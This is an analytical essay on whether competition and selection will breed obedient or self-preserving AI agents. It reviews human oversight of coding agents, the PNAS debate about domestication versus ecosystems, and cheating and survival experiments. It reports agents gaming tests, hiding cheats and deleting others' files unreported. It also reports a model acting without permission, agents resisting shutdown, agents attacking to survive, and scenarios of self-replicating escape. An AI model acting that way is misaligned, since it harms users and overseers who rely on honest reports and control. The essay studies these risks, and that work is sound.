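Real reviewers may be closer to the second case. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company stopped asking most individual users of its coding agent to approve each action. Users had been approving 97% of requests. In an experiment, a research firm had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused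 about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

On the figures above, human review at 13.6% would save 27 cents per action, and the automated checker would save $1.78. Anthropic also reports that business users who switched to the checker produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). This evidence is limited because Anthropic sells the product, the testers had no project of their own to protect, and the people who switched may have been busier to begin with. Still, a competing software company would find even a much smaller gain hard to ignore.

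Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse over time. People who approve a long stream of routine requests stop paying close attention, which the researchers call approval fatigue. People who hand over the work itself lose the skills they would need to spot a mistake. A company might therefore drop human approval because its reviewers have become ineffective, even though its own use of agents made them so. Mitchell and colleagues would rather companies redesign the job, for example by rotating reviewers and adding pauses at important decisions. These measures take time, so a firm under pressure from competitors has a reason to skip them.

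Deployers also have reasons to restrict their agents, since they bear the losses from many of their agents' errors and reliability is still a serious problem. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in real or pilot use between April and November 2025. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams gave up some of what their agents could do to keep them under control. Two-thirds of the agents had minutes or longer to respond, so delay mattered less than one might expect. If an agent takes five minutes to prepare an insurance form that used to take an hour, a clinic still saves time even when somebody reads it.

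Liability strengthens this caution only if the deployer has to pay. In the example above, a firm that bore a tenth of the damage would expect to lose 20 cents an action, so even a perfect reviewer would not be worth 50 cents an action to it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that accountability becomes harder to trace as AI systems act more autonomously. If so, removing human approval may also make the firm harder to hold liable, which would weaken one of its main reasons for keeping that approval.

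Surveys from 2026 suggest that more organisations let AI agents act on their own than can fully oversee them. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do. In a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders covered by *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026), 41% said their agents could make or approve material business decisions. Only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Oversight can also slow agents down. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 75% of 1,667 executives said governance, risk or compliance work had delayed action by AI.

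Other firms give agents almost no freedom. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) found that every wholesaler in its survey, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not carry anything out. These numbers are hard to compare with Zorz's, because an organisation that lets an agent book meeting rooms might truthfully say that the agent acts without sign-off. But they suggest that agents' autonomy varies greatly by industry, and that many firms are in no hurry to increase it.

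Firms can also become less willing to give agents autonomy. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% either let agents change live systems based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Differences in who answered may partly explain the fall, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition only pushes firms towards more autonomy.

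Competition does seem to be removing step-by-step approval, at least in software, but it has given firms much less reason to give up the ability to stop an agent, which costs them almost nothing to keep. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the coding agent let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, because they had stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble. The automated checker similarly hands decisions back to the user after blocking three actions in a row.

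### Protecting its own continuation

Some self-maintenance is ordinary good engineering. A shop wants its email agent to restart after a crash, keep backups and move to another server if the first one fails. An agent that does all this will win customers from one that needs a technician whenever something fails.

But the shop will also want to replace the agent one day. If a newer agent would save $500 a month, the shop loses $500 for every month the old one delays the handover. AI models improve quickly, so such replacements will be common. Customers therefore have good reason to pay for agents that survive accidents and to avoid agents that resist their owners.

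Reliability and resistance to shutdown may be correlated traits. An agent that can copy itself to a new server during a power cut has the skills to do the same when somebody tries to shut it down. Customers also like agents that take care of their data, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments agents resisted deletion much more often when it would have destroyed a clinic's only copy of its notes. Selecting for reliability could therefore also select for some resistance to shutdown. A shop might use an agent for two years and try to turn it off only once, and customers can't avoid a trait they never see, so the amount of resistance that persists would depend on how often they encounter it.

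An agent can also stay in use without doing anything to protect itself, if replacing it is inconvenient. Pan and colleagues found that a new model can break a system that a team has built around an older one, and that some teams keep the old model running for this reason.

Some people who expect AI agents to spread beyond human control concede that there is little direct economic incentive to build independent ones. A business that wants invoices paid or an event organised can use an agent with a short task and a clear owner. An agent with long-term plans of its own would be harder to direct and no better at these tasks. This is a large concession, because it means customers would not be paying for independence, the trait that matters most here. On this view, independent agents would appear anyway, through mistakes, malice, or a gradual increase in autonomy that went further than anyone intended.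 Once there were enough of them and they varied enough, selection would favour replicators, meaning agents that spread because they are good at copying themselves. They would spread without benefiting people, much as a cancer grows without benefiting the body.

Mistakes are bound to happen if there are enough agents. Suppose ten million are running and each has a one in ten million chance of getting loose and being able to support itself (an invented figure, since nobody knows the real one). The chance that at least one does is then about 63%. But most mistakes would not produce such an agent, because a forgotten agent usually has a credit card that expires, no way to find customers and no instruction to copy itself.

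People might release self-copying agents without any market pressure to do so. A criminal might do it to steal money, and someone else might do it as an experiment or for fun. This would be a crime problem, much as computer viruses are. The possibility makes independent agents more likely to appear, but it does little to support the claim that competition produces them.

The gradual route is the only one that runs through ordinary competition. The evidence on human approval supports its early stages, since firms do hand over more decisions as they gain experience and as checking becomes a burden. The later stages are less convincing. Dropping step-by-step approval can raise a deployer's profits, but she loses money by letting an agent keep all its profits and ignore instructions, so autonomy should stop growing once it is no longer profitable for her. It could still grow through neglect,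 because an owner with 5,000 agents may keep every legal right to stop them and never look at most of them. She is least likely to notice an agent that covers its own costs, because she gets no bills for it.

After that, the outcome depends on whether an independent agent can more than replace itself. If each one leaves an average of 1.1 agents a month later, counting itself if it survives, a single agent becomes about 300 in five years and more than 90,000 in ten. If the average is 0.9, the line dies out, and new escapes only replace old ones. So even a very rare accident could matter, but only if the average is above one. The claim that replicators are inevitable in the long run assumes that the average will be above one despite fraud checks, bans by hosting companies and competition from agents that have owners.

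An agent without an owner has one advantage over competitors with owners, because it doesn't have to pay anyone a profit. If a programming job costs $30 to do and an owner insists on $5 of profit, her agent has to charge $35, while an independent one could charge $30 and still cover its costs. But the independent agent has to find hosts that will run it, replace accounts that freelance sites close, and get through bad months without anyone to give it more money. If that adds more than $5 to the cost of a job, the agent with an owner can charge less.

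## Do buyers and developers breed AI to be obedient instead?

Most AI agents have owners, and Boudry and Friederich think this largely determines which traits selection will favour in them. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but so does dog breeding, and breeders have made many breeds gentle by killing dogs that attack people or not letting them have puppies.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

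Very different populations can meet those conditions. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compares them in a "Darwinian space", where each dimension is a feature that makes evolution more or less typical of natural selection. These features include how accurately offspring resemble their parents, how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and whether small changes in design produce small changes in fitness. Empires are a marginal case because strong ones grow and weak ones shrink, but none clearly has offspring.

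Boudry and Friederich think AI development is also fairly different from typical natural selection. Animals inherit mostly from their parents, but an AI company can copy a good idea from any competitor, which mixes the lines of descent and leaves less for selection to act on. Engineers also replace whole designs at once instead of changing them slightly.

Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. An engineer can foresee which changes are worth trying and decide which results to keep. They think deciding what to keep matters more, because a breeder who kept only the gentlest puppies would get gentle dogs even if every mutation were random.

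They judge domestication by who controls reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control and breed on their own have gone feral. AI models are still domesticated, because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw. OpenAI built GPT-5, for example, rather than GPT-4 producing it by copying itself and competing with other models outside human control.

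By this test, however, Agent A's descendants are feral, because the engineer wrote the rule for copying but never chose between the copies. They are feral even though they all run on a language model that a developer trained to be obedient. The same agent can be domesticated in its weights and feral in its prompts and notes.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to argue that AI will evolve, but his prediction that it will be selfish depends on selection being blind, as it is in the wild. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the distinction doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but they think it is crucial to which traits selection favours.

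Domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs, such as the American Bully XL, to be aggressive, and an army could likewise select the AI systems that kill most effectively. Boudry and Friederich claim only that people who want docile AI can select for it.

They also deny that fierce competition makes this impossible. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents are expensive. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

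An airline's customers are on the plane, so they have an interest in its safety. A company that uses an agent to send sales emails suffers if the agent ignores its instructions, but doesn't suffer much if the agent misleads the recipients. The comparison with aviation is therefore better evidence that buyers will demand obedience than that they will demand safety for everybody else.

Boudry and Friederich concede that engineers understand AI far less well than they understand aircraft. Breeders worked in similar ignorance for thousands of years and sometimes produced harmful results, such as poisonous new varieties of potato. Boudry and Friederich argue that ignorance makes accidents more likely but doesn't make selection blind, because the breeder still decides what to keep.

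Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money for many generations. They can't rule out that an accident or a malicious person will start such a process, but they disagree with him about whether an ordinary competitive market would start one.

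### What happens without a breeder

In their April 2026 PNAS paper, Müller and colleagues separate breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. Breeding of this kind already exists. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists some of the paper's examples, including Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, which improve prompts by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. Researchers have used similar methods to find prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

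One of their examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs in Tierra copied themselves, with occasional errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray gave them no task. Shorter programs soon appeared that had lost their own copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. These parasites had less to copy, so they could multiply faster. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

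In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry accepts that Ray's Tierra simulation produced selfish replicators, deception and arms races much like those in nature. This is good evidence that software can become exploitative without intelligence once nobody is choosing which programs survive. But Ray started with a program that could already copy itself, computing time was free, and nobody was trying to delete it. Tierra therefore provides little evidence about whether commercial agents would ever reach that starting point.

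### Does breeding for intelligence weaken control?

Müller and colleagues think breeding could fail even while people control reproduction. Farmers have selected animals and plants for traits such as fur colour, milk taste and cob size, none of which affects the farmer's ability to control them. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues describe as "closing the very gap that enables human control". Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds in its announcement *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that domestic animals became easier to control over thousands of years of breeding, whereas more intelligent AI will be better at deceiving people and escaping.

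This is a claim about correlated traits, so the Price equation can show when it would hold. Suppose each agent has an ability a and an obedience o, and its fitness is a + w·o, where w is how much buyers care about obedience compared with ability. If copies are exact, average obedience rises when the following covariance is positive and falls when it is negative:

**Cov(a + w·o, o) = Cov(a, o) + w·Var(o)**

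Var(o), the variance of obedience, measures how much obedience differs between agents. Suppose it is 1 and the covariance between ability and obedience is −0.5, meaning that abler agents tend to be less obedient. Obedience then rises only if w is more than 0.5, which means buyers care more than half as much about obedience as about ability. If they care only a third as much, the agents they buy become less obedient, even though every buyer would have paid extra for an obedient one. If ability and obedience are unrelated, any preference for obedience increases it.

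Boudry thinks an AI's capability and a desire for dominance are unrelated. For decades, developers have selected chess computers for playing strength, and the machines are now far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. He argues that a desire for dominance has to be programmed directly or arise from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess suits his argument because nothing a chess program learns would help it escape. An agent that writes software, manages servers and handles passwords does learn skills that would help it escape, though it doesn't necessarily develop any tendency to try. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that some of this tendency can appear without blind selection, since none of the models that resisted shutdown or replacement had evolved in the wild. Boudry would probably say the models were imitating human writing, but an imitated tendency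 could still become more common if it were correlated with something buyers wanted.

### Many breeders with different aims

Müller and colleagues object in their PNAS paper that Boudry and Friederich's argument assumes centralised control. When a developer makes a model's weights public, anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. Müller and colleagues write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology".

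Boudry replies that selection still counts as breeding when many people do it. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from the decisions of thousands of people, often without their knowing that they were shaping a species. He adds that people with different aims will pull AI in different directions, as they did with dogs, which makes it less likely that one selfish type will take over everywhere.

That is plausible for traits that only some people want, but less convincing for a trait that helps an agent stay in use whatever people want it for. Suppose ten groups of users each select for a different skill, and in every group, agents that are awkward to uninstall stay in use slightly longer. The agents' skills will diverge across the groups, but agents in all ten will become harder to uninstall unless users notice and start avoiding the awkward ones.

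Müller and colleagues also point out that selection continues after a developer releases a model. The developer may want docile agents, but a social media platform may favour agents that keep people scrolling or get past filters, and criminals may favour agents that are good at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this and compares such products to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. The harm comes from people pursuing profit, so he sees no need to call the product selfish. Doing so would be like saying that poodles' genes manipulate us into liking fluffy dogs, which adds nothing to the explanation.

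He seems right about the word "selfish", but agents that people breed on purpose can still be life-like. A spammer might run 1,000 agents and each week copy the ones whose accounts have survived the longest. The agents would soon become very good at resisting removal. They would count as domesticated, because the spammer controls the copying, but they would be a nuisance to everyone else. If the spammer went to prison and the program kept running, the agents would be feral and would already have traits that help them survive.

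The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks an agent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests it on coding problems. Since the agents write code, an agent that gets better at coding may also get better at producing its successors. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are moving closer to an ecosystem.

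Boudry disagrees because people chose the tests, SWE-bench (fixing bugs in software) and Polyglot (a set of coding challenges). An agent's score on them largely determines whether it has offspring. This is clearly breeding if the criterion is who controls reproduction. But people control it only through the score. If somebody replaced the score with the money an agent had earned that week, the same procedure would favour any behaviour that made money, including behaviour its owner had never thought of.

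### Faults that breeders cannot see

Boudry published a shorter version of his argument as a commentary in PNAS. In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry stress that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour alone, as a farmer judges a cow without looking at its genes. This makes it difficult to test for rare but catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry agrees that this carries some risk but notes that nearly all breeders in history have worked the same way.

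The risk is greater with software than with dogs because a missed fault affects every copy of a model rather than a single puppy, and those copies do a huge number of tasks. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it will cause about ten disasters a day.

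A deceptive agent that understood what its developers were selecting for could get past them by behaving well until they released it. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an agent must already be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. For natural selection to have made it selfish, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

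Müller and colleagues are less concerned with where deception comes from, because even deception that comes from training gives an AI system leverage over people. That leverage might help the system gain the ability to copy itself with variation and so start an ecosystem. Boudry doubts that current models deceive anyone in the relevant sense. A moth with misleading wing patterns has more offspring because it fools predators, but he argues that a deployed language model's "future propagation" doesn't depend on whether it fools anybody. He thinks models trained on human writing simply produce deceptive text where a person might.

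This seems too strong for a market. Suppose an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, and the customer doesn't check, pays, leaves a good review and hires the same kind of agent next time. That design spreads because the false report worked, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. Harris's deceived evaluators have the same problem. Boudry's better reply is that AI companies retrain models when they find deception, so deceptive models do worse in the long run, but this only applies to deception that somebody finds.

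The rest of the exchange is mostly about urgency. Müller and colleagues had asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, and they cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage with a very long history in the wild, while people have bred AI from the start. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new diseases reach humans were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have limited them.

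They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry answers that excessive caution also causes harm, such as the deaths from air pollution when countries burned fossil fuels instead of using nuclear power. Still, both sides would ban the release of self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, add that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

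### Why AI need not inherit animal drives

The engineer Eric Drexler reaches conclusions similar to Boudry's by a different route. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame*, he starts from the principle that whatever does the selecting determines what survives. An animal has to stay alive to reproduce, so all its abilities evolved to serve survival and reproduction. Training instead adjusts an AI model's weights to reduce its errors, and researchers keep the designs, training methods and data that produce useful results. Neither process rewards a particular running system for continuing to run.

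Often there is no single system that could survive. An AI product may use dozens of models for a few moments each, or a fleet of machines may pool what each one learns, so the knowledge lasts even if no individual machine does. Drexler therefore sees intelligence as a resource that people can organise, rather than as a creature with its own interests.

He accepts that models can pick up goal-seeking behaviour from human writing, but thinks learned habits are easier to change than basic drives. He is more worried that AI will become too good at pleasing people. Social media algorithms that companies optimised for engagement have caused addiction and polarisation without pursuing any goals of their own.

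Drexler makes a strong case that self-preservation does not automatically come with intelligence, since he needs to show only that some highly capable AI can do without it. But his principle also applies after a model leaves the laboratory. Agent A's line continues only while its agents can pay their bills, so bankruptcy helps determine what survives. Drexler himself mentions profit maximisation by AI or corporate entities as one way that self-preserving behaviour could develop. His argument is therefore much less reassuring about agents that depend on their earnings than about models that a company maintains and sells.

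### Are the models on sale obedient?

If the market breeds AI for docility, we would expect the models on sale to mostly do as they are told, and developers to withdraw the ones that don't. Boudry believes this is already happening. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's view that pressure to release new models has also given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools.

Some of the best evidence comes from the AI security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went public in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here means finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly, or crossing a line to get it done. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that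 another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios, and their results varied enormously:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
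| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The low rates show that a developer can produce a capable agent that rarely cheats. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make some of the most capable models. This counts against the idea that more capable models must be less obedient, though both companies may simply put more work into preventing cheating.

The high rates show that a model can cheat in more than half of its runs and still be on sale. Gray Swan measured behaviour, not sales, so its results don't show whether buyers mind the cheating. Grok 4.7 might be losing customers, or its customers might not have noticed. Buyers can compare models more easily now that the results are public, so a later round of tests could show whether the worst ones improve or disappear. The test also provides little evidence about life-like behaviour itself, since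 an agent that deletes somebody else's file to finish a job isn't trying to keep itself running.

Gray Swan's other tests fit Drexler's worry about pleasing people. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) and 30.7% for dark patterns (tricks that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make). A company could sell such a model successfully for years if its users enjoyed the flattery and didn't notice the tricks.

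Buyers may even reward cheating by accident. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold. A buyer who compared only pass rates could easily choose a worse model because it cheated more.

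The experiment also tested obedience directly, using instructions that listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than they had without the stricter instructions. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test.

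The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar problem when it tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats its cheating rates as minimum estimates, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases. These were demanding technical tests, so the rates may not apply to an agent that answers customers' emails. But cheating is harder to select against when agents hide it.

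In September 2026 OpenAI acted as a breeder when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned debut, as Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Compared with its predecessors, the model was better at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse at reporting honestly what it had done and at asking permission before going ahead. It sometimes used outside tools without permission when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

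Both sides of the PNAS debate can find support in this. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable and less obedient than the model before it, the combination Müller and colleagues fear. But OpenAI noticed and refused to release it, as Boudry would expect. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. The test doesn't measure everything OpenAI was worried about, so it can't show that the company fixed the original faults, but the result suggests that a loss of obedience need not be permanent.

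The cancellation is weaker evidence about buyers, who never got to choose or reject the model. OpenAI may have expected them to dislike it, or may have feared lawsuits, regulators or a serious accident after a summer of reports about AI systems misbehaving. Zeff writes that major developers rarely drop a release over safety. A company that was short of money or further behind its competitors might have released the same model.

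Finally, an agent that behaves well alone may not behave well in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

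Cheating spread in these experiments even though no agent had offspring. Boudry and Friederich expect copying between lineages to weaken natural selection. It may well do so, but it can also spread behaviour that no breeder chose. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore approve a model that behaves differently when a customer runs hundreds of copies together.

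## What happens when language-model agents compete in experiments?

Vaid's agents picked up cheating from their teammates, but none of them could go out of business. An experiment on market competition needs agents that can fail and, if they succeed, pass something on. The arithmetic market that Pilgrim and colleagues described in October 2026 meets both requirements.

### A market for arithmetic

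Each run began with 20 agents, all using the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 with slightly different versions of one short system prompt. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency, earned 100 for any answer, and went bankrupt if their balance fell below zero. New agents replaced the bankrupt ones, using rewritten copies of the most profitable survivors' prompts.

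The researchers compared two payment rules. One charged agents 500 units for a wrong answer and nothing for tokens. The other charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote and nothing for wrong answers. They ran each market ten times, and also ran ten neutral populations with no payments, from which they removed two agents at random each round.

At the start, agents got 37% of the answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per problem. Such an agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market, so it went bankrupt after about five rounds. It could break even by getting 80% of the answers right in the market where errors cost money, or by writing no more than 100 tokens per problem in the market where tokens cost money.

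| Payment rule | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round | Original family lines left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| No payments | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

The agents inherited prompts in ordinary English, so anyone can read what evolved. Late prompts included instructions to work step by step and double-check where errors cost money, and lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" where tokens did. When the experiment ended, the average agent in the market that charged for tokens was writing 160 tokens and losing 60 units a round, so there was still pressure to write less.

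About half of the rise in accuracy might have happened anyway. Accuracy rose by 57 points where errors cost money and by 29 points in the neutral runs, which had no payments. The difference in final accuracy (94% versus 67%) is statistically significant, but the difference in token use between those two groups is not. The token market provides stronger evidence of selection, because its population moved in the opposite direction from the neutral runs. In eight of its ten runs, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

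The agents could not have been scheming, because they had no memory or feedback and no access to the market's payment rule. The model that rewrote the prompts had no access to the rule either. An agent instructed to stay silent had no way to work out that silence saved money. The experiment is therefore unusually clear evidence that selection can shape agents without any reasoning on their part.

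### Correlated traits

The token market didn't penalise accuracy, but accuracy fell anyway because it is correlated with token use. The correlation was 0.82 across the experiment's 1,751 agents, which means that differences in token use statistically account for about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy. It was almost as high in the neutral runs (0.78), so it comes from how the model works and not from either market.

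Suppose one agent writes 400 tokens and is right 80% of the time, while another writes 100 tokens and is right 10% of the time. In the token market, the first agent loses 300 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fourth round, while the second breaks even. If a copy of the second agent then replaces the first, the pair's average accuracy falls from 45% to 10%.

Most real businesses pay for tokens and lose something when an agent makes mistakes. If the market above charged for tokens and fined agents 500 units for each error a customer noticed, the careful agent would do better only if customers noticed more than about 86% of errors. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both token use and errors. They expect the problem to be worst where customers can't or don't check the work.

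The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that accuracy depends on token use, but a company that selects agents for low cost or high customer ratings may not know what else it is selecting for. Reliability might be correlated with resistance to shutdown, for instance, but we can't tell from this experiment. The researchers used their own software to do all the copying, never asked an agent to shut down, and didn't measure self-preservation. The agents also never traded or communicated, and they all used the same model on one kind of problem.

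### Trade and running costs

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds some of the missing features with a population of agents that pay one another. Agents with different specialities, such as planning or checking, bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. The winner pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward its step earns. For example, if a planner pays 5 to go first, a solver pays the planner 8, and a checker pays the solver 10 and collects a reward of 20, their profits are 3, 2 and 10. Agents also pay rent. Those that fall into debt disappear, and rich ones become templates for new agents.

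On a standard set of mathematics problems, a population of agents based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B improved from 15.9% to 57.0% in its best run. A single agent that could work on the whole problem without restrictions scored 51.9%, which was below the population's best run but above its average of 43.9% across runs. Selection with trade can therefore make agents more useful when the reward depends on correct answers. Qi and colleagues designed the system to improve performance, so their results are weak evidence about whether such agents would hoard money or resist removal.

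*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied five agents, each using a different small model. The agents earned energy by answering exam questions and lost it with every token they wrote. A model with 9 billion parameters, or weights, lost 50% more energy per token than one with 4 billion. An agent that ran out of energy stopped, unless another agent gave it some.

When agents were instructed to maximise their own energy, the three smallest models lasted all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones lasted an average of 14 and 5 rounds and received no donations. When agents were instructed to maximise the group's total energy, one of the small models used 29% of its actions to make donations and sometimes ran out of energy as a result.

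The researchers also let agents cancel the reward for a job, which would hurt any rival who attempted it. Only one agent did this, four times. Agents competing for themselves were more often selfish in a subtler way. They advised several rivals to attempt the same job, which would make those rivals split the reward, while planning to do something else themselves. But the agents had been told to survive and gather energy, so their behaviour is weak evidence that agents would try to do either without instructions. Agents that ran out of energy also had no successors, so no habit could spread by inheritance.

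### Scarcity and threats

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for self-preservation in agents that had not been told to survive. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple creatures search a grid for sugar. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid, where moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and finding food provided 50. Agents could also share energy, use 150 units to reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. Agents died when their energy ran out.

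With plenty of food, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially. Most reproduced at around the 150-unit minimum, though some built up larger reserves first. All the agents had the same system prompt, so selection had no inherited differences in instructions to act on.

The researchers then put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure that lay beyond a strip of deadly poison. The eight models behaved very differently:

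| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked after being told it was a game | Shared energy with the other agent | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 33% |
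| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The sharing rates are for the version that didn't mention a game. Before one attack, an agent sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 didn't fit that pattern in this test.

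The poison test is also hard to interpret. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini always obeyed, so the poison clearly made a difference, although GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead despite the poison. But an agent that expects to die before reaching the treasure has a reason to turn back even if it cares only about the treasure.

A common objection to such experiments is that the models may be imitating familiar stories. Human writing is full of people fighting over the last of the food, and the prompt told agents that they could "attack and kill" others. The researchers got similar results with milder wording, but GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when they told it in one added sentence that it was a player in a simulation game. They took this as a sign that the original aggression reflected a genuine survival instinct, but the added sentence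 could equally have led the model to imitate a different kind of story.

There may also have been too few trials to settle the matter. The published rates and averages fit six trials per condition, which would mean that GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials in one condition and one of six in the other. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the models had formed real goals or were matching patterns in text.

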